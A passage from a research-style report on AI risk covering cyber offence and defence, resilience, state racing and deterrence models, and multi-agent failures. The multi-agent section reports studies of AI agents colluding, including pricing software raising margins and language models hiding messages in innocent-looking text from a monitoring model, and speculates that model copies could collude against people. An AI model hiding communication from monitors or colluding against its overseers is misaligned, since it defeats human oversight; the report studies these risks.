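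| Time for half of the unprotected organisations to install the fixes | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 2% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |

Three more months make little difference to an organisation in the slowest group. In the middle group, extending the buffer from four months to seven cuts the exposed share from 50 to 25 per cent, while installing fixes three times as fast cuts it to 13 per cent with no extension. An early forecast is useful even before anyone has the new model, because organisations can use the time to replace unsupported software, list the machines they own and practise installing urgent updates.

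The calculation assumes that the open model arrives on schedule. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Progress could also be so fast that several threats arrive at once and the same engineers have to deal with all of them.

### What the cyber evidence of 2026 shows

The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks and the Lyptus Research trend are strong evidence that AI has become better at attack. Attempts are also cheap. A long run with an open model costs an estimated $46, so $46,000 would pay for attempts on a thousand companies, and attackers could tolerate a low success rate. If the length of hacking tasks AI can do keeps doubling about every six months, it would more than double during a seven-month buffer.

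None of these results shows that attackers are ahead overall. A test of how far a model gets through a network measures only attack, but the network's owner could use the same model to find the weak points first. To compare attackers with defenders, researchers would have to give both sides AI and as much time as they would have in practice to find, fix and exploit flaws.

Developers have begun to give selected defenders early access to models that are good at hacking, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Bernardi and colleagues recommended this kind of staged release in 2024, to give society more time to adapt and to let defenders use better systems than most attackers have. Early access works best when the selected defenders maintain software that millions of other people use. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, published by the American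 law and national security publication Lawfare, recommends such "one-to-multiple" defences because one browser update can protect far more people than one company's security team. A firm that relies on old software written only for itself may get no help, because nobody in the selected group is looking for its flaws.

Staged access also gives power to whoever chooses the defenders. Another article in Lawfare objects to government licensing of new models through a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority, where good relations with officials might count as much as safety. It also points out that rules about releasing models don't cover how companies use them internally. A distributed world that protects itself this way needs a few companies and officials to have the strongest tools first, at least for some months.

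The evidence on whether defenders are winning is mixed. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* describes a decades-long advantage for attackers across the whole internet. Aspen Digital, which looked for reductions in threats, vulnerabilities and their consequences, suggests that defenders may finally be gaining momentum, especially in software security. It notes that most security statistics describe individual companies and few track the whole of cyberspace over time, so nobody could previously tell whether defenders were improving. Attacks can also become more damaging even as software improves, if attackers concentrate on users who haven't updated.

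Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests a more direct test, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search the same program independently, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. If one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 10 are the same, the program has about 40 × 50 / 10, or 200. The better team has found only a quarter, so more searching by both sides would still favour attackers. If 32 are the same, the total is about 63, the better team has found about 80 per cent, and more searching by both sides would favour defenders. Two teams using the same AI would find too many of the same flaws, making the program look safer than it is.

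The best study available in 2019 suggested, though not conclusively, that attackers and defenders rarely find the same software flaws. If so, extra effort by both sides would have helped attackers. Since then, better AI may have moved some programs past the point where more effort starts to help defenders. Staged access sometimes gives defenders a head start, but to know whether they are ahead, we would need to know how many flaws they find first and how many users install the fixes in time.

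### Software, disease and physical defences

Software is in one important way the easiest case for defenders, because a fix can be copied with almost no effort, while biological and physical defences have to reach people and places one at a time. The table applies the three kinds of adaptation to different threats. The measures against cyberattacks and election manipulation come from Bernardi and colleagues, and those against pandemics come from Toner and Buterin.

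| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Trace and prosecute attackers | Find and fix flaws, share warnings | Backup power, quick repairs, compensation |
| Engineered pandemic | Screen orders for DNA | Filter indoor air, detect outbreaks, wear masks | Make vaccines and treatments quickly |
| Election manipulation | Criminalise it, check that accounts belong to people | Label the source of images, warn voters | Investigate, and rerun the vote in extreme cases |

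In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin hopes that people around the world could have vaccines within a month of a pandemic's start. If cases double every three days, an outbreak grows about a thousandfold in that month, so other defences have to slow it first. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades because buildings already filter their air and 60 per cent of people follow advice to wear masks when a sensor detects the virus and to stay at home when infected. Suppose each case would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If the people who follow the advice infect 60 per cent fewer others, the average drops to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the average would be 1.9 and the outbreak would keep growing.

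Filters also help with Sotos's worry that each of a million possible attacks might need its own defence, because they work against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has designed yet. The defender has to cover every important building, which is expensive but finite, instead of anticipating every virus. Writing software in ways that rule out whole classes of flaws has a similar advantage. Biological attackers also face slow laboratory work that hackers do not, so slower defence in biology doesn't necessarily leave defenders worse off than in software.

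Some physical defences may never catch up by spending more. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires two interceptors at each incoming missile. If each interceptor hits its target 80 per cent of the time, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. If all of those strike the ship, it takes two hits on average when 50 missiles face 100 interceptors, and 20 when 500 face 1,000. The defender can't pack interceptors closely enough to block every missile because they would get in one another's way, so the second condition for a reversal isn't met. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against swarms of drones has better prospects, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

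### Resilience or non-proliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should prepare society to cope with AI rather than try to stop it from spreading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* supports this view by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping those weapons from spreading has taken international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. This has worked at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that governments can control.

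Toner imagines a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI resembles this case, so permanent non-proliferation would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Resilience also protects against harms that don't involve AI. Backup power helps a hospital whether a hacker, a storm or a careless engineer cuts off its electricity.

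The main objection is that resilience requires a chance to recover. People made roads and cigarettes less deadly after seeing the damage, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that some harms could become permanent if left unchecked even briefly. Quicker repairs would limit the damage from ordinary attacks but would not make an unrecoverable one less likely. Toner does not claim that adaptation would be enough against AI that humans can't control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than they are.

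Non-proliferation does not fully protect against unrecoverable harms either. If it only delays access by a few years, the danger returns when the delay ends. Safety then depends on defences that work the first time, such as clean air that stops an outbreak before anyone has identified the virus, or on lasting control of something scarce that attackers need, such as made-to-order DNA. Toner supports targeted delays and Buterin would accept a temporary pause, so they disagree with supporters of non-proliferation mainly about how long restrictions should last and what they should cover. A company can hold back a model for a few months by itself, but keeping a capability from everyone indefinitely would require rival states to enforce the same limits, including on their own armies.

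## Rivalry between states: racing, pre-emption and deterrence

Rival states find it hard to accept limits on their own armies because each worries about what the others will do with AI. That worry could lead to a war nobody wants, or to a race in which everyone cuts corners on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state racing for superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war, or winning and then losing control of what it has built. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. Losing control of a superintelligence would also harm countries that never took part in the race.

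### From uncertainty to war

States can count a rival's missiles and aircraft, but AI capabilities are harder to measure. A model is a file on a server, and even its developers often misjudge what it can do. Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how AI has changed the balance of power. One state may also have secretly broken into another's networks, so that the victim enters a confrontation without knowing how weak it is. Two states could then go to war, each believing it would probably win.

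Uncertainty also worsens the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, disagree about how dangerous an AI race would be, but several stress that civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. A rival who sees a new data centre can't easily know whether it will be used for medical models or cyberweapons.

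States may fight even if they know each other's strength exactly, because they expect the balance of power to shift. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them. War would do 0.2 of damage to each side, and today each would have an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. If AI is about to cut one state's chance to 10 per cent, fighting later will be worth −0.1 to that state. It would prefer a lasting share of 0.4 to war now, but once it is too weak to threaten war, it can't make its rival keep to the deal. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments, which would solve this problem, but states would have to make them before the shift.

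The calculation is very different for nuclear powers. If war carried a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange whose damage was ten times the value of the disputed prize, fighting today would be worth −0.7. Leaders would attack only if they thought waiting would be even worse, perhaps because they expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy their state.

Karl Mueller, writing in the RAND collection, considers a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme the most likely path from an AI race to war. Attackers could target data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves or the people who build them, using anything from missiles to assassination. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than how fast it is actually improving. For example, if China's leaders expected to copy American breakthroughs and put them to better use, they would want American research to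 continue and would spy on it rather than attack it.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with the other over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visible signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could create similar pressure. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

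In a crisis, AI could also leave leaders less time to think. In the RAND collection, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "flash war" in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and cause serious damage before people understand what is happening. Trading programs did much the same in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. A hotline between leaders would be too slow unless both governments had prepared for this. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might also automate the decision to launch them. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

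In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could be safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do. Similar uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. Once AGI exists, governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Kreps imagines many independently built forecasting systems with common formats, not one system run by the United Nations, so her proposal would suit a distributed world.

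Kreps assumes that governments can see one another's test results and use of computing power, and she puts AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, little of the murky period is left to shorten, and states have little time to agree on shared forecasts. Kreps admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, so a race could easily destroy the transparency her argument depends on.

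### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Much of the fear of a sudden shift in power rests on the idea that AI could make nuclear weapons useless. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks this is very unlikely. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. An attacker could escape that threat only by destroying virtually all the weapons in one strike or by building a near-perfect defence.

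A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it had 1,000 independent steps that all had to work, and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing its moves at random, which even a superintelligence couldn't predict. Missile defence could also fail, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it is worried about American missile defences.

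Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of a nuclear exchange. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. He points out that North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its main adversaries, yet its weapons protect it against invasion. So even if AGI made one country enormously rich, that wealth wouldn't let it conquer a nuclear rival. Fearon concludes that the fear of coming second doesn't justify an all-out race or a preventive attack. He worries more about individuals and small groups getting weapons of mass destruction.

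Fearon's argument gives strong reason to doubt that a state would launch a calculated first strike, but weaker reason to doubt that it would launch one in panic. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if no such strike was possible. Fearon accepts this danger, and also accepts that states would build up their forces to keep deterrence working, which would bring its own risks. Some of the countermeasures he describes are alarming, such as smuggling small nuclear bombs into an enemy's country in advance.

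Nuclear deterrence also protects few countries directly, and Fearon expects AGI to make conventional forces more effective against states without nuclear weapons. He thinks better targeting would probably favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground, but early adopters might still seize territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. If many states had powerful AI but only nine had nuclear weapons, some of the others would have a new reason to want nuclear weapons.

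### Why racers take risks

A race can end in disaster without a war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives everyone a payoff of 0.

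Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Since dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, a large μ means capability matters more than willingness to take risks.

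Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ / (en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Doubling the number of teams halves the precautions each one takes, unless they were so safe to begin with that they had room to spare.

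If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its level of precaution at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. At maximum enmity, the leader takes as many precautions as it can while still beating a second team that takes none. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so with more teams the race tends to be closer and the winner less careful. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

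| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

These percentages depend entirely on the chosen numbers and are not forecasts. In these examples, danger increases with more teams, more enmity and more knowledge. But extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. In this case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

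Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict Kreps, who wants states to know more about one another, but they are concerned with different dangers. Knowing a rival's capability may prevent a war that begins with a miscalculation, but it also lets the state in the lead work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. The leading AI companies have recently scored close together on public benchmarks, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close race that everyone can see is among the most dangerous. States might reduce both dangers by sharing their safety methods and intentions while revealing less about who is ahead.

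Some evidence suggests that real competitors behave as the model predicts. Brundage points out that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. External testers often had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants developed AI less safely when they fell behind. The behaviour of companies and of people in a simplified game is only indirect evidence about governments, which have more to lose but may also fear falling behind more.

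### When a selfish state would pause

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. They ask when a state that cares only about itself would pause the development of superintelligence. Their model has two states, which they call the Frontrunner and the Laggard, and four main variables:

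- Δ is the Frontrunner's lead in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, where winning safely is worth 1.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. When it is high, even a big lead doesn't guarantee victory.

A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1. A state that races has 0.85, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. State 1's expected payoff is

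P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

The first part is what it expects if it wins, and the second is what it expects if its rival wins. C appears in both because a catastrophe hurts everyone, whoever caused it. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If only one state races, that multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

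With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equally capable states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause or both race. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent. The table gives a state's payoff for three values of C.

| This state's choice | Rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
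| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If losing control is three times as bad, each state does better by doing whatever its rival does, whether that is pausing or racing, so they are in an assurance game. If it is ten times as bad, pausing is better even when the rival races, because the added risk of losing control outweighs the better chance of winning.

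The switches happen at exact thresholds. Let P be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. A state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1

and to pause alone against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1

For two equal states, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If one state is ahead, each state has different thresholds. Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to define four "strategic worlds". The table shows when each world occurs for equal states, and when the Frontrunner's lead is large enough to win 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice.

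| World | Stable result | Value of C, equal states | Value of C, clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, Laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the first threshold for equal states drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ has almost the same effect, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less.

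Rendall and colleagues attribute one argument for racing to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. In the Subversion world's example with a clear leader, the Frontrunner's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 6 per cent, even though the Laggard keeps racing. A lead can therefore help, but only if the leader slows down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, and they warn that China might attack before the United States got far enough ahead.

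The model may make pausing look better than it is. A "pause" here means both states take full precautions, after which one of them still wins safely. In a true moratorium, nobody would get the benefits of superintelligence while it lasted. In the model, pausing also removes all the risk, which a real pause might not do.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are signs of concern, but we can't infer from them whether any head of government would put C at 1 or at 10. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

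In the Trust world, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race. Rendall and colleagues think the United States is in danger of making this mistake. China does not seem to be racing for superintelligence, at least in public, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip exports, which a country would not do if it thought everything depended on winning. But China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States was.

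Repeated encounters would not necessarily help the two sides build trust. In Root's model they make matters worse, perhaps because a player who wins an AI race may never be punished.

The prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, with its payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone and 1 each for a mutual race, shows how this could work. A side that cheats gains 1 once but loses 2 in every later round, so restraint holds if each side values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If cheating has a 50 per cent chance of winning for good, and so of earning 4 in every later round, each side must value the next round at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If that chance is two in three or more, no threat of later punishment is enough to sustain restraint.

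### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

If a state that cheated might win permanently, its rivals would have to stop it before it won. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run, and if that failed they could physically damage data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that no state will try to win outright if it expects others to stop it.

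MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is usually obvious. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the danger arrives, based on what it thinks a rival's research will produce. Hendrycks and colleagues thus rely on the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace, while Mueller and Rendall's team fear such an attack. In Root's model, mutual sabotage is the bad equilibrium that the two powers fall into, rather than a deterrent.

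*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an online essay by a RAND researcher, objects that the basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Subtle sabotage may only delay a project, while an open strike on a nuclear power's territory could start the war it was meant to prevent. The target could also spread its work across many sites or hide it. If AI can improve itself through better software alone, the decisive phase might be over before a rival noticed it. Defenders of MAIM could reply that even a moderate chance of losing a very expensive training run might make a government hesitate.

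Another problem is that some attacks are cheap and hard to trace. Mueller divides the ways to prevent attacks on AI programmes into three: making them likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and giving rivals a reason not to attack. The first works poorly against cheap attacks, which may be worth trying even if they will probably fail. Retaliation requires knowing who was responsible. The third might include openness about research or agreements to share technology, which could also reduce the original uncertainty.

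*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. The aim is to avoid disaster however AGI develops. These preparations would make a preventive attack on the United States less tempting. But the security dilemma applies here too, because rivals might see the same preparations as an attempt to escape their deterrence.

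### What changes with more than two powers

Root's model and the four strategic worlds both assume two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that computing power and talent are concentrated in two countries, but they expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states. Their formula can be extended to n equal states, each with a 1/n chance of winning if all of them pause. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the value of C at which a universal pause becomes stable rises from 1.6 for two states to 3.1 for five, and approaches 4.2 as n grows. If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, two states can therefore sustain a pause but five cannot.

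Each state in a larger group has less chance of winning without cheating, and so less to lose by taking risks. It also finds it harder to be sure that the others will comply. Bargaining over a share of the benefits might restore some of the incentive to wait.

Deterrence by sabotage also becomes more dangerous as more states take part. If each state has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of wrongly concluding that a given rival is making a bid for dominance, two states watching each other have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With five states, each watching the other four, the chance is 64 per cent. As in the unilateralist's curse, one mistaken state is enough to start the fighting. States that share intelligence would make fewer such mistakes, but faulty shared intelligence might mislead them all.

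But winning may also be less valuable when there are more powers, because the losers could join forces against the winner. If that reduced W from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for five equal states would drop from 3.1 to 1.9, and a universal pause would again be stable when C is 3.

Some measures can work however many states are involved. Every state is safer if its rivals keep control of their AI, so a state that finds a reliable way to align superintelligence has a selfish reason to share it. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing the method becomes more valuable as the number of developers grows, since any one of them could otherwise cause a catastrophe. But the recipients would still have to use the method, and if it slowed them down, they would be as tempted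 to cut corners as before.

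## What happens when very many AI agents interact

Even if every developer adopted a reliable alignment method and each AI system did just what its owner wanted, the systems could still do harm together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can decide later. One such assistant would be a nuisance, but if everyone had one, restaurants would turn people away while many of their tables sat empty.

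Developers mostly test their models one at a time, so they could easily miss problems like this. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between checking that each agent is safe and knowing that the whole system is.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In *conflict*, their goals partly differ, and they fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This definition covers overfishing as well as war. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another.

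To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Ordinary copies of the model failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised copies failed in 31. Each specialised copy had learned a workable rule, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

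The best evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted software in 2017 that adjusts prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 per cent after adoption. The software did not need instructions to collude, because a program that learns from its profits can learn to avoid price wars. However, researchers inferred the collusion from the margins and did not observe an agreement.

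Agents that can write may also collude in secret. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models tried to hide messages in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18 per cent, although nobody had trained either to do it.

More capable agents should be better at avoiding miscoordination, because they can explain their plans to one another and predict what others will do. Hammond and colleagues do not expect greater capability to reduce conflict and collusion in the same way. In those cases the agents' goals are at odds with what people want from the group, and more skill may only help the agents pursue those goals.

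### Experiments with shared resources

GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tested whether language models could avoid conflict over a shared resource. Groups of agents fished in a lake, grazed animals on common land or managed industrial pollution. According to Hammond and colleagues, the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. When one agent took too much, the others often responded by taking more.

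One agent taking slightly more than its share can exhaust a resource that several agents depend on. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. They can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If one of them takes 12 instead, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tonnes to 96, 88, 72 and then 40, and the agents empty the lake in the fifth month. If it takes 20, they empty the lake in the third. The other four could prevent this by cutting their catch to 7.5 tonnes each, but the agent taking 20 would get more than twice as much as each of them.

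A mixed population can therefore fail even if most of its members behave well. It needs some way to keep agents from gaining by taking too much, such as excluding those that do, and the other agents have to notice the problem within a few months.

In another 2024 study, Vallinder and Hughes tested whether cooperation would develop over generations of agents. Each agent could give away some of its resources, and the recipient got twice what the giver lost. The most successful agents survived, and new agents learned from their strategies. Cooperation grew among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not among those running GPT-4o. Since the outcome under the same rules depended on the model, a good result with one model is little reason to expect a good result with the next.

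All these models are now old. The groups were also small, as in the orchard experiments by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, and some problems appear only with many agents.

### Why size can make a network unstable

Two agents are enough to start a runaway process. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept repricing a biology textbook in response to each other until both offered it for about $24 million. If one program always charges 99.8 per cent of its rival's price and the other charges 127 per cent, the price rises by about 27 per cent each round. Starting from $100, it would pass $24 million in 53 rounds. Either program would be harmless with a competitor whose price was fixed.

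In 1972 the ecologist Robert May worked out when disturbances grow in a large random network. Each of its S parts returns to normal at a rate of 1 if the others leave it alone. A share C of the possible links between parts exists, and each link pushes a part up or down at random with a typical strength s. Small disturbances die out if

s√(SC) < 1

In a network of S parts, where any two are linked with probability C, each part has about SC links. The pushes it receives through these links are random and partly cancel out, so their combined strength is about √(SC) times that of a single push. The network is stable as long as this combined push is weaker than each part's own tendency to recover.

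If the parts are AI agents that run the same model, their reactions may not cancel out. For example, they might all sell when a price falls. If every link pushes in the same direction with strength s, the condition becomes much stricter:

sSC < 1

The table shows the strongest links that a network can tolerate under each condition if 1 per cent of the possible links exist.

| Number of agents | Links per agent | Limit on s, random pushes | Limit on s, all pushes the same way |
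|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

A network that works well with a thousand agents may become unstable with a hundred thousand, even if the agents themselves are the same. A successful small trial is therefore weak evidence that a large deployment, in which each agent deals with many more others, will be stable.

But engineers don't have to connect agents at random. If each agent keeps about ten links however many agents there are, the limit for random pushes stays at about 0.32. Splitting 100,000 agents into 100 markets of 1,000, with very few links between markets, has much the same effect. Engineers can also make each agent recover faster after a disturbance. An agent that recovers twice as fast can tolerate links twice as strong. Links that correct errors help too, as when one agent supplies what another has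 run short of.

May's condition applies only to small disturbances around a steady state, and a steady state may be undesirable. For example, a market where petrol stations quietly keep prices high could be very stable. An unstable network may also settle into a better state instead of collapsing. The condition is most useful as a warning that adding agents and links can remove an unnoticed safety margin.

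### Many copies of a few models

Copies of one model also make the same mistakes, so a large population may be much less diverse than it looks. If n agents have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average judgement is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten independent ones, and adding more barely helps. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of agents is worth more than two. Naam's hope that people can use one company's AI to check another's therefore depends on how different the companies' models are.

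One possible advantage of similarity is easier cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Hammond and colleagues note that some philosophers think an agent should reason differently when its opponent is very like itself, because its own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. With the same payoffs, an agent that reasons this way expects more from restraint than from racing if the chance that both make the same choice is above two-thirds. Other philosophers reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. If AI systems did reason this way, copies of a model might cooperate without any treaty or enforcement, but they might also find it easier to collude against people.

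### General intelligence from many narrow agents

A group of agents may also have abilities that none of its members has. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI might first appear this way, as a "patchwork" of agents that are each too limited to count as AGI. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One divides up the work and later combines the results, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends.

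Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an economic reason to expect this. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents and use software to send each task to a suitable one. Common communication standards make this easier. The agents' capability as a group could grow gradually, or a better way of assigning tasks could suddenly make existing agents much more capable together. People might not notice at first, because no developer would have a single new model to test.

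The paper suggests watching for groups that routinely solve problems their members cannot, across many kinds of task, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. This standard is stricter than the one behind RAND's claim that a distributed superintelligence already exists, because the group must show general ability as well as outperform its members. How much human help to allow is still a matter of judgement. Tomašev and colleagues would count, in a weaker sense, a group that hires people for narrow tasks, provided the AI agents set the goals.

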